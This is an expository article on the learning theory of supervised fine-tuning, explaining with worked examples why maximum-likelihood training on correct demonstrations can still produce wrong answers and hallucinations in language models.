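# Why maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on demonstrations can produce wrong answers

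## Training on demonstrations and what counts as a wrong answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage at which developers train a language model on examples of good answers. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model writes fluently, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. So developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with one answer, and train the model further to make the demonstrated answers more probable. The demonstrator is the person or program that wrote the answers, such as a paid writer, a specialist or, often, another language model.

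The fine-tuned model then answers prompts that nobody demonstrated, and some of its answers are wrong. Some of these errors occur because the model copies demonstrators' mistakes. But the model can also give wrong answers when every demonstration is correct, and theorists have given several explanations for this that do not obviously agree.

### The training objective

Fine-tuning usually minimises log loss, often called cross-entropy loss. The log loss on a demonstration with prompt x and answer y is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after seeing x. The loss is zero if this probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

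A model produces an answer token by token, so the probability of the whole answer is a product. If y consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the last of which marks the end, then

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives

−log π(y | x) = −log π(t₁ | x) − log π(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditioned on the correct earlier tokens. The whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The training program adds up these losses over the demonstrations and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the total.

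Pretraining minimises the same quantity on ordinary text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two stages as one mathematical problem, with some caveats, so results about pretraining are relevant to fine-tuning too. The match is imperfect because fine-tuning starts from a model that already contains a great deal of information and uses far fewer examples.

Suppose ten people respond to the prompt "Name a prime number below 6", which has three correct answers. Six write 2, three write 3 and one writes 5. If the model gives these answers probabilities a, b and c, its total loss is −6 log a − 3 log b − log c. The probabilities can add up to at most 1. At the minimum they add up to exactly 1, and moving a little probability from one answer to another doesn't reduce the loss, which requires 6/a = 3/b = 1/c. The loss is therefore lowest when a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and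 c = 0.1, which are the frequencies in the sample.

Other ways of answering the same prompt have higher losses, but the losses do not track accuracy:

| Probabilities for 2, 3, 5 | Probability for 4 (wrong) | Total log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 8.98 | 100% |
| 0.54, 0.27, 0.09 | 0.10 | 10.03 | 90% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 10.99 | 100% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 18.54 | 100% |

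The model in the second row gives a wrong answer one time in ten. It still has a lower loss than two models that are never wrong, because it more closely matches how often the ten people gave each answer.

This calculation assumes that the model can set its probabilities for one prompt freely, but in a real network all prompts share the same weights. The result also depends on which answers were sampled. Chen and colleagues point out that for a prompt with two possible answers, the probability that minimizes the loss again equals the observed frequency, so an answer missing from the demonstrations gets probability zero. An answer that the demonstrator gives one time in a hundred will be missing from ten demonstrations about nine times in ten.

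### The formal set-up

Most of the definitions below come from *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025). A policy assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. A language model is a policy, and so is the demonstrator, written π̃. The learner receives m pairs, each consisting of a prompt drawn from a distribution D and the demonstrator's answer to it.

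A reward function r⋆(x, y) gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Under right-or-wrong grading the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. "Correct" means worthy of full marks, which is more than true: "an even number" is a true reply to "What is 7 × 8?" and earns nothing. The value of a policy is its expected reward,

V(π) = E[r⋆(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x).

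When answers are graded right or wrong, a policy's value V is its accuracy. The learner's task is to find a policy π̂ that does nearly as well as the demonstrator π̃, meaning V(π̂) ≥ V(π̃) − ε for some small ε. The learner never sees r⋆ and gets no feedback on its own attempts.

To learn from demonstrations, a learner must assume something about what it is looking for. It may assume that the demonstrator belongs to a known set of policies, the policy class Π. Or it may assume only that the true reward function belongs to a known set, the reward class R, and assume nothing about the demonstrator's habits. For a mathematics course, Π would have to describe how particular students write out their solutions, while R need only describe what makes a solution correct. The capacity of either class is the logarithm of the number of its members. Joshi and colleagues note that if a neural network with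 N parameters of 32 bits each computes the reward, the capacity of R is at most 32N, so one can think of capacity as roughly the number of parameters.

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the policy in Π that gives the demonstrations the highest joint probability, π(y₁ | x₁) × … × π(yₘ | xₘ). It is also the policy with the lowest total log loss, because that loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Fine-tuning therefore searches approximately for the MLE among the policies that the network can represent. If Π is small and contains the demonstrator, there is a strong guarantee that the MLE's value is close to the demonstrator's.

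The answer y counts here as a single choice, even though it can run to thousands of tokens. One could instead treat each token as a separate action in a Markov decision process, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each action leads to a new state. In text generation, though, the new state is just the old one with a token added, nothing outside the model intervenes, and the reward normally comes only at the end. Choosing tokens one after another is therefore equivalent to choosing a whole text, and the product formula converts between the two descriptions without loss. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues use the simpler model, a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a prompt, picks one answer and receives a reward.

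In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same equivalence to argue against the popular idea that models make things up because they predict one word at a time. They point out that any distribution over texts implies a distribution over next words, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Treating an answer as a single action works when the model writes it in one go, but less well when the model searches the web partway through, because it doesn't generate the search results. This view also obscures the answer's length, which matters for coverage.

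### Matching the demonstrator and answering correctly

Many different texts can correctly solve the same competition problem in mathematics. One solution may use algebra and another geometry, one may prove its lemmas in a different order, and one may write "hence" where another has "therefore". Joshi and colleagues use the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the set of texts that would earn full marks on a problem is unimaginably large and a contestant needs to write only one of them.

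A learner could aim to reproduce how often the demonstrator gives each answer, which is called distribution matching, or cloning. If the expert uses induction in seven solutions out of ten, the model should too, and it should also match the expert's punctuation. Alternatively, the learner could aim only for value, which here means writing a correct solution in any style.

A learner that exactly copies an always-correct demonstrator is also always correct, but a learner can be always correct without matching the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues prove this with a deliberately trivial case in which there are infinitely many questions, each with at least two possible answers, and every answer is correct. A learner reaches value 1 with no demonstrations. Yet no number of demonstrations is enough to match every possible demonstrator, because the answers to one question need not carry any information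 about the demonstrator's preferences on another.

They conclude that question answering should aim only at value. Where people disagree about the answer, they think a model should describe the uncertainty instead of imitating the spread of opinion in a training population. This is hard to dispute for mathematics and code. It is less clear for a request such as "suggest a name for my café", where a user who asks five times wants five different names, though even that user doesn't care whether each name appears exactly as often as some demonstrator would have chosen it.

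Log loss measures how closely a model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. Developers who use it to obtain correct answers are relying on a closer match to make the model more accurate. The table above shows that when the match is imperfect, a lower loss does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### Hallucinations and other wrong answers

Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer is any answer with reward 0. Hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, are one kind. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. A misspelt word, an unfinished proof and a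 program that crashes are also wrong answers, but they are not hallucinations.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus definition, and finds that most papers on hallucination measure a single error rate without separating types of error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want authors to state what they take as the reference for truth. Suppose a passage in the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The model has hallucinated if the reference is the passage, but not if it is the real world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would also exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but training has led it to sound sure. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with their formal definition, under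 which any false claim in the output is enough, and it would rule out much of what Kalai and colleagues mean by hallucination.

Statistical theory has its own definition, which Das and Srivastava (2026) give in *Innovation*. A fact is any statement that the data source has some chance of producing, and a hallucination is any other statement. Neither depends on whether the statement is true. This hardly matters for birthdays, since each question has one right answer. But for the Olympiad problem, a valid proof that no demonstrator would ever write is a hallucination by this definition and a correct answer by the reward. A theorem about one kind of error may therefore not apply to the other.

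The framework of Kalai and colleagues is closer to the reward. They divide plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and assume only that the source never produces an error, so there may also be valid responses it never produces. The main difference is that they count "I don't know" as valid, whereas it scores zero on an ordinary exam. Under exam marking, a model falls short of full marks by its error rate plus its abstention rate.

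### Errors that correct data do not prevent

If one of the ten people in the prime-number example had written 4, the policy with the lowest loss would answer 4 a tenth of the time. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and cite evidence that language models repeat falsehoods from their training text. The obvious remedy is cleaner data, and the discussion below does not cover these errors.

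Other errors would remain after the cleaning. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. A model can make this error without any false record of the birthday, as long as the training data do not establish the date.

To isolate errors of this second kind, theorists usually assume that every example is correct. Das and Srivastava call this assumption a significant simplification. It does little to weaken a proof that errors must occur, since flawed data would probably make the errors worse. It matters more for a proof that some learner succeeds. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) observe in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that human demonstrators have limited expertise and that model-written demonstrations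 can be faulty. A guarantee that requires perfect demonstrations may therefore not apply to the data that developers have.

Three accounts of the remaining errors differ on whether the model errs because it matches the data or because it fails to. According to the capacity account, a question can have so many correct answers that the policy class is either too large for the data to narrow down or too small to include the demonstrator's policy. Maximum likelihood may then select a policy that answers wrongly. According to the calibration account, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its source must give some probability to falsehoods about facts that the training data rarely or never mention. According to the coverage account, a model can have a low average loss and still give some good answers so little probability that sampling rarely produces them.

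## Why maximum likelihood works when the demonstrator comes from a small policy class

Training on log loss has strong theoretical support when the policy class Π is small and contains the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues, who also show where maximum likelihood fails, prove that the MLE then comes close to matching the demonstrator's distribution, so its value is not much lower than the demonstrator's. They add that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case under this assumption.

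### The distance between two policies

The argument measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))²,

where the sum runs over every outcome z. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. An outcome here is a prompt together with an answer. The prompts come from the same source whichever policy answers them, so the distance between two policies is the average, over prompts, of the distance between their answers.

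Suppose the demonstrator answers the earlier prime-number prompt with 2, 3 and 5, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives these answers probabilities 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and the wrong answer 4 probability 0.10, is at squared distance 0.103 from the demonstrator. Nearly all of that distance comes from the wrong answer. The demonstrator never answers 4, so the term for 4 in the sum is (√0.10 − √0)² = 0.10, which is the model's error rate.

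The same holds for any demonstrator who is always correct. Each wrong answer adds its full probability to the sum and no term is negative, so the model's error rate is at most H². The converse fails, because a model that answers 2, 3 and 5 equally often never makes a mistake but is slightly further from the demonstrator, at 0.108.

### How fast the distance shrinks

Maximum likelihood can select a policy π over the demonstrator π̃ only if π gives the demonstrations at least as high a joint probability. Since the demonstrator produced the data, the average of √(π(y | x)/π̃(y | x)) over one demonstration is Σ√(P(z)Q(z)), which equals 1 − H²/2, where H² is the squared distance between the two policies. For m independent demonstrations, the average of the product of these square roots is (1 − H²/2)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−mH²/2). The product is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability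 that it reaches 1 is no greater than its average. The probability that π gives the demonstrations at least as high a joint probability as π̃ does is therefore at most exp(−mH²/2).

There are at most |Π| rivals, so the probability that any rival at least this far away catches up is at most |Π| exp(−mH²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

H² = 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE is within this distance of the demonstrator. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, because each extra demonstration multiplies the chance that another policy in the class fits the data at least as well as the demonstrator by a factor below 1.

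Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the bound with this constant. Joshi and colleagues have a larger one, 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m, because they take it from a theorem that also covers infinite classes and classes that lack the demonstrator. Their bounds on the loss of value are:

- V(π̃) − V(π̂) ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m, if the demonstrator always gives a best possible answer;
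- V(π̃) − V(π̂) ≤ √(6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m), for any demonstrator in Π.

Suppose the class has a million policies, the learner sees 10,000 demonstrations and δ is 0.05. Then log(2|Π|/δ) is the natural logarithm of 40 million, about 17.5, and six times this divided by 10,000 is 0.0105. If the demonstrator is always right, the trained model will be wrong at most about 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the model may fall about 10 percentage points short of the demonstrator's accuracy. With a trillion policies, these figures rise only to about 1.9% and 14 percentage points.

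The second bound is much weaker because small differences in accuracy are hard to detect when the demonstrator errs. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, the demonstrator is right half the time, and a rival policy is right 49% of the time. The rival is one percentage point worse, but the squared distance between them is only 0.0001, so it takes tens of thousands of demonstrations to tell them apart. If the demonstrator is never wrong, a single demonstration to which a rival assigns zero probability rules that rival out. Joshi and colleagues also give a bound that moves smoothly between the two cases. Its slow term is proportional to √Δ, where Δ is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible value. This bound therefore puts a demonstrator who is right 99% of the time much closer to the error-free case than the second bound does.

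These guarantees hold for any reward function, which is useful because the learner never sees the reward. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that if the reward can be any function between 0 and 1, the worst possible loss of value equals the total variation distance between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A learner that knows nothing about the reward can therefore keep its worst-case loss small only by closely matching the demonstrator. The case against cloning depends on the learner knowing something about the reward, such as that it belongs to a small class.

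### Long answers

The bounds above do not depend on the length of an answer. This is surprising, because people who train machines to imitate have long worried that errors compound. If a self-driving car drifts slightly from the demonstrated path, its camera views the road from an angle that no demonstration covered, so the car steers worse and drifts further. Similarly, a language model that writes one odd token must continue a text unlike those it learned from.

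Earlier theory counted the fraction of steps at which the learner disagrees with the demonstrator. If the fraction is ε, an answer has n steps and the total reward is at most R, the loss of value can be as large as about Rnε, since one early mistake may ruin everything after it. Foster and colleagues combine this with the usual estimate of ε to get a bound of order

Rn log(|Π|/δ)/m.

In tasks that give a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals n, so the bound grows with n². A task ten times as long then needs a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. If text receives a single grade at the end, R = 1, but the bound still grows in proportion to n. With the million policies and 10,000 demonstrations above, and ignoring constant factors, the bound for a 1,000-token answer is over 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

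Foster and colleagues prove a bound of 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/m for log loss when the demonstrator always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a single final grade, the bound is 1.4%, regardless of how many tokens the answer has.

Log loss achieves this because its sum over tokens is also the log loss of the whole answer. Suppose a model gives each token of a 1,000-token demonstration a probability of 0.999. It will reproduce the whole text only 37% of the time, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. The training loss already includes this compounding of small errors, since the loss is about 0.001 per token but about 1 for the whole answer. The model's input contains the demonstrator's tokens during training and its own tokens afterwards, but this doesn't change the chance that it departs from the demonstrated answer, because the two texts are identical until the first departure.

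Counting wrong tokens can work as well as log loss if every policy in the class is deterministic and training finds a perfect fit. But training a large network stops short of the exact minimum. Foster and colleagues show that an optimisation error of ε can reduce value by about Rnε with token counting, but only by about Rε with log loss.

The bound can still depend on answer length through the size of the class. If each position had its own separate policy, log|Π|, and therefore the bound, would grow in proportion to n. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, uses the same weights at every position, so longer answers do not necessarily require more parameters.

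Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so the policy class contained the demonstrator. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, they varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and adjusted the rewards to keep the demonstrator's total the same. The gap between the imitator's total reward and the demonstrator's did not grow with length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. But when a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to more invalid answers for the same number of demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, and report that a proxy for the demonstrator network's capacity, based on its weights, grew with length. This evidence fits the theory but is indirect, and the bracket task was the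 only language task of the four they tried.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) makes a related point about agents that work in a computer terminal. Two policies may behave identically for the first ten commands and differently afterwards, so longer demonstrations give the learner more policies to tell apart, and the effective size of the class grows. The effective size can never exceed the size of Π, so this growth is consistent with a bound that doesn't depend on length. But a bound that uses the full size of Π may not show how much easier the short task was.

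### A class that is too large or lacks the demonstrator

The guarantee requires a small policy class that contains the demonstrator. A real network's class is far from small if every setting of the weights counts as a policy. With a billion 32-bit parameters, log|Π| could be as large as about 22 billion, and the bound for an always-correct demonstrator would fall below 100% only after about 130 billion demonstrations. Fine-tuning works with far fewer, presumably because it starts from a pretrained model and can easily reach only a small part of the class, though the theorem does not establish this.

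The second condition fails under misspecification, when no policy in Π is the demonstrator's. This can happen when developers train a small model on the output of a much stronger one. It also happens easily when a question has many correct answers, which is where Joshi and colleagues find that maximum likelihood fails. Their general theorem allows for misspecification by adding a term to the bound on H²:

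2 log(Σ P(z)²/Q(z)),

where P is the demonstrator's distribution and Q is that of the policy in Π that makes the term smallest. If Q equals P, the sum is 1 and the term disappears. If Q gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does even occasionally, the term is infinite.

Suppose the demonstrator gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the best policy in the class always gives the common answer. The squared Hellinger distance between them is only about 0.01, yet the extra term is infinite. If the policy instead gives the uncommon answer a probability of one in ten thousand, the term is about 1.4, still too large for the bound to be informative. The policy may be good, but the theorem does not guarantee that maximum likelihood will find it.

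Rohatgi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can in fact pass over a good policy, and that the damage grows with the length of the answer. With numbers filled in, one of their examples works as follows. Answers are 1,000 tokens long and there are only two possible tokens. Every prompt has one correct answer, which the demonstrator always gives. About 69% of prompts are "common", 0.1% are "rare" and the remainder are easy. The class contains two policies:

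| | Mistake | Share of prompts answered wrongly | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Chooses every token by coin flip on rare prompts | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| Policy B | Gets the first token wrong one time in five on common prompts | 14% | 0.15 |

Policy A is far more accurate, but minimizing log loss selects policy B. When A flips coins, it gives the correct answer a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its loss on that single demonstration is 693. Right-or-wrong grading would count the same failure as one error. Policy B gives the correct answer to each common prompt a probability of 0.8, so its loss there is only 0.22. More data will not reverse the choice, because the comparison already uses the average losses that a larger sample approaches. In the general example, the ratio between the two error rates grows in proportion to the length.

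This is consistent with the length-free bound, which assumed that the class contains the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage when no token is more than W times as probable under the demonstrator as under any policy in the class. The MLE's squared distance from the demonstrator is then at most of order (n log W)/δ times that of the best policy in the class, plus terms that vanish as the data grow.

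Changing the loss on each token would not remove the dependence on length. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which every method that adds up separate token losses has a squared distance of order n times the best available. The case is artificial because each position has its own parameters and the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ⁿ, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy real models lose. They also describe a method, the ρ-estimator, whose error stays within a constant multiple of the best policy's at any length. It compares whole answers and replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so that one answer with almost no probability under a policy cannot outweigh all the others. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to avoid the problem, but the method has to test each candidate policy against its strongest rival, which makes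 it impractical for large networks.

### Models that cannot represent the right answer

In the example above the class contained a good policy and training chose another. Sometimes the class contains no good policy at all. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a kind of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. They consider two prompts, each equally likely:

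- "She lost it and was completely out of…", where the correct continuation is "her mind";
- "He lost it and was completely out of…", where the correct continuation is "his mind".

A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it must assign the same probabilities to the completions in both. If it outputs "her mind" with probability p, it is right with probability p after "She" and at most 1 − p after "He". Its average accuracy is therefore at most one half, whatever p is and however many correct sentences it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues obtain the same figure from a general result that links a model's errors to how well it could be used to classify answers as valid or invalid.

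A longer window would include the pronoun, so the model could get both right. But the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with the window's length, and so does the amount of data needed to learn what follows each one. Enlarging the class to include the demonstrator therefore means that it takes more demonstrations to narrow the class down. Modern networks ease this trade-off by sharing what they learn across contexts, instead of storing a separate entry for each sequence.

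They can still be poor models of particular tasks. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and told them to give just the number, and only if they knew it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

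One difficulty is that the models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. A model that answers immediately must therefore already have learned which letters each token contains. Writing the word out letter by letter turns the task into a series of easy comparisons. Kalai and colleagues infer that, if the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task, and that the data were not the main obstacle.

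The comparison is less clean than the trigram example. V3 had to answer without commentary, so it could not use the method that worked for R1, and the test does not separate the effect of different weights from the effect of writing out the work. It also does not prove that a network answering immediately cannot represent the correct count, since training may have failed to find weights that do. Kalai and colleagues classify both possibilities as poor models, but the remedies differ. A class that lacks the right policy has to change, while a class that contains it may only need better training.

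## Why it can fail when many answers are correct

A policy class large enough to contain the demonstrator can be too large to narrow down with the available demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to avoid when questions have many correct answers, and they propose assuming a small reward class instead. Under that assumption, they prove that the two most natural versions of maximum likelihood can produce wrong answers to almost every prompt, even when there are only two candidate rules and the demonstrator never errs.

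### From one rule to infinitely many policies

A correct demonstrator gives only answers that a given rule accepts for each prompt, but a learner cannot infer from the rule how often the demonstrator gives each one. If a prompt has three correct answers, the demonstrator may give them in any proportions, and these may be quite different for the next prompt. Infinitely many policies are therefore compatible with a single rule.

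The number of possible policies stays enormous even if the demonstrator must choose evenly among some subset of the correct answers. Three answers have seven non-empty subsets, so 100 prompts allow 7¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 3 × 10⁸⁴. The logarithm of this number is only about 195, but it grows in proportion to the number of prompts. The bound for maximum likelihood, 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m, therefore falls below 1 only when there are about twelve times as many demonstrations as possible prompts, and a learner with that much data could look up the answers.

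Going from policies to rules causes no such explosion. Each policy in a class Π defines a rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy sometimes gives, so there are at most as many rules as policies. The true grading rule may not be among them, but this does no harm if the demonstrator is always correct. Every answer the demonstrator sometimes gives then earns full marks, so a learner that satisfies the demonstrator's rule also satisfies the true one.

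Any method that works for small reward classes therefore also works for small policy classes, but the reverse need not hold, so a small reward class is the weaker assumption. This comparison depends on the demonstrations being correct, because a rule built from a fallible demonstrator's answers would also accept their mistakes.

The two assumptions are equivalent when every question has exactly one correct answer, because the rule then determines the policy. The argument therefore applies mainly to tasks with many correct answers, such as writing proofs, programs and essays, and adds little for questions with only one, such as when a person was born.

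### Prompts that the demonstrations do not cover

Maximum likelihood needs a policy class to search. An obvious choice is every policy that would always be correct under some rule in the reward class, since this is sure to include a correct demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two rules:

- the strict rule accepts only 0, whatever the prompt;
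- the lenient rule accepts both 0 and 1, whatever the prompt.

The strict rule is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0. But the lenient rule accepts every answer, so the policy class contains every possible policy.

The log-likelihood of a policy π is

Σ Nₓ log π(0 | x),

where the sum runs over the prompts in the sample and Nₓ is the number of times prompt x appears. It reaches its maximum, zero, when the policy always answers 0 on those prompts. The sum has no term for any other prompt. A policy that answers 0 on every demonstrated prompt and 1 on all others therefore has the highest possible likelihood, although it has only memorised a list and is wrong about everything else.

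The proof makes this policy almost always wrong by using far more prompts than demonstrations. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely prompts. The demonstrations cover at most 1,000 of the prompts, so the policy's accuracy is at most 1%.

The number of prompts here depends on the number of demonstrations. If there were still 100,000 prompts when the sample grew to a million demonstrations, only about five would have no demonstration, and the failure would almost disappear. The theorem shows that no single sample size is enough for every source of prompts. This is still a serious limitation for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users can phrase questions in so many ways that nearly every prompt is new.

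Fitting the data is usually enough when each question has one correct answer. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of prompts then has more than a 1% chance of conflicting with each demonstration, so the chance that it fits 1,000 of them is below one in 20,000. If questions can have several correct answers, a rule can also be wrong because it accepts incorrect answers along with all the correct ones. Correct demonstrations never conflict with such a rule, because they contain no examples of answers that should be rejected.

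However much data the learner gets from this demonstrator, it can't determine whether the strict or the lenient rule is true, but it can answer 0, which is correct under both. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example of the same kind. On each of infinitely many prompts, the correct answers are either 1 and 2 or 1 and 3, with no pattern from one prompt to the next. A learner can't learn the full set of correct answers, but it is never wrong if it always answers 1.

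Log loss does not use this information. It depends on the probability of the demonstrated answers, not on how many of the surviving rules would accept some other answer. Joshi and colleagues construct a learner that does use it, and the number of demonstrations it needs is proportional only to the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Chakraborty and Ma later proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

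### A smaller class without the demonstrator

If the class of all correct policies is too large, the natural way to shrink it is to keep only one policy for each rule, the one that gives equal probability to every answer the rule accepts. The policy class is then exactly as large as the reward class.

This solves the problem of the strict and lenient rules with a single demonstration. The strict rule's policy gives the answer 0 a probability of 1, while the lenient rule's policy gives it only one half, so maximum likelihood selects the strict rule and the learned policy answers 0 everywhere. But the demonstrator may not choose evenly among correct answers, and a class that contains only policies that do would then leave out the demonstrator's policy. Joshi and colleagues show that this can be just as damaging.

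The construction needs only one prompt. One version has twenty possible answers, labelled here as S, A1 to A9 and B1 to B10. The true rule accepts eleven answers (S and all the Bs), while a rival rule accepts ten (S and all the As). S is the only answer that both rules accept, and the demonstrator always gives it.

| Policy | Chooses evenly among | Probability of S | Log loss per demonstration | Accuracy |
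|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule's policy | S, B1–B10 | 1/11 | 2.40 | 100% |
| Rival's policy | S, A1–A9 | 1/10 | 2.30 | 10% |

The rival's policy has the lower loss, so maximum likelihood selects it. That policy is right only when it answers S, which is one time in ten. Each demonstration multiplies the rival's likelihood relative to the true rule's by 1.1, so the ratio is 2.6 after ten demonstrations and about 14,000 after a hundred. More data therefore favors the wrong policy more strongly. If the rival accepts a hundred answers and the true rule a hundred and one, accuracy falls to 1%, and larger sets bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

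A model that chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts gives each one more probability when the rule accepts fewer answers. A narrower rule has this advantage even if the answers it accepts beyond the demonstrated ones are wrong.

Maximum likelihood has worked as intended here by selecting the rival's policy, which is closer to the demonstrator than the true rule's policy is. Their squared Hellinger distances from the demonstrator are 1.37 and 1.40, both large on a scale that ends at 2. The general bound for misspecified classes does not rule out this outcome, because its extra term is at least 2 log 10, or about 4.6, which is more than the largest possible distance.

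The selected policy gives some correct answer a probability of one in ten, and Joshi and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind. This guarantee helps users who can sample many answers and check them, but it is little help to someone who asks only once.

The example requires a demonstrator who never gives a B answer, because the rival's policy gives those answers probability zero and a single one would rule it out. Real networks almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose instead that each policy spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the answers its rule accepts and 1% evenly over the others. The rival's policy still has the lower expected loss as long as the demonstrator gives B answers less than about 2% of the time, even though its accuracy is about 11%, against 99% for the true rule's policy. The failure therefore requires only a strong habit, not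 an absolute one, but demonstrations with more varied answers would quickly favor the true rule's policy.

The larger class of all correct policies would have worked for this prompt, since it includes the policy that always answers S. So each class works on the example where the other fails, but the examples can be combined so that both fail. Suppose the same twenty answers and two rules apply to 100,000 different prompts, and the learner sees 1,000 demonstrations. In the larger class, one of the policies with maximum likelihood gives A answers to every prompt without a demonstration and is right at most 1% of the time. Among the even choosers, maximum likelihood still selects the rival, which is right 10% of the time, although always answering S would be right every time.

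### When copying is impossible

The bounds for small policy classes rely on the model coming to resemble the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues' trivial case, in which every answer is correct, shows that this kind of argument cannot work for small reward classes in general.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 demonstrations drawn from 20,000 equally likely prompts, each with two possible answers. A separate coin flip for each prompt decides in advance which answer the demonstrator always gives. The demonstrations cover at most half of the prompts. On any other prompt, the learner has no information about the coin flip, so its total variation distance from the demonstrator averages one half, whatever probabilities it chooses. Over all prompts, the distance averages at least one quarter. However large the sample, the same bound holds when there are twice as many prompts as demonstrations.

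A model in this position would score poorly on log loss, the usual measure, even though it never gives a wrong answer. On uncovered prompts, no learner can bring its average log loss below log 2, or 0.69, while the demonstrator's own loss is zero. Some of a fine-tuned model's loss on held-out demonstrations may likewise reflect the demonstrator's arbitrary choices rather than the model's accuracy.

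This result removes the standard reason for expecting maximum likelihood to give correct answers. It does not show that maximum likelihood gives wrong ones, because every policy here is correct, including the MLE. The evidence of failure comes from the strict and lenient rules and from the twenty answers.

Joshi and colleagues draw from this a principle that they credit to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, that one should not solve a harder general problem on the way to an easier specific one. They think recovering the true rule is also more than the task requires. The demonstrations fit the strict and lenient rules equally well, so a learner cannot tell which is the true one, but it can give an answer that both accept.

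### The limits of a small reward class

A small reward class is a weaker assumption than a small policy class, but it can still fail because the class may not contain the true rule. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David study a learner that answers questions one after another and sees one correct answer after each. They show that if no rule in the class is exactly right, the number of errors the learner makes beyond those of the best rule can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with three candidate rules.

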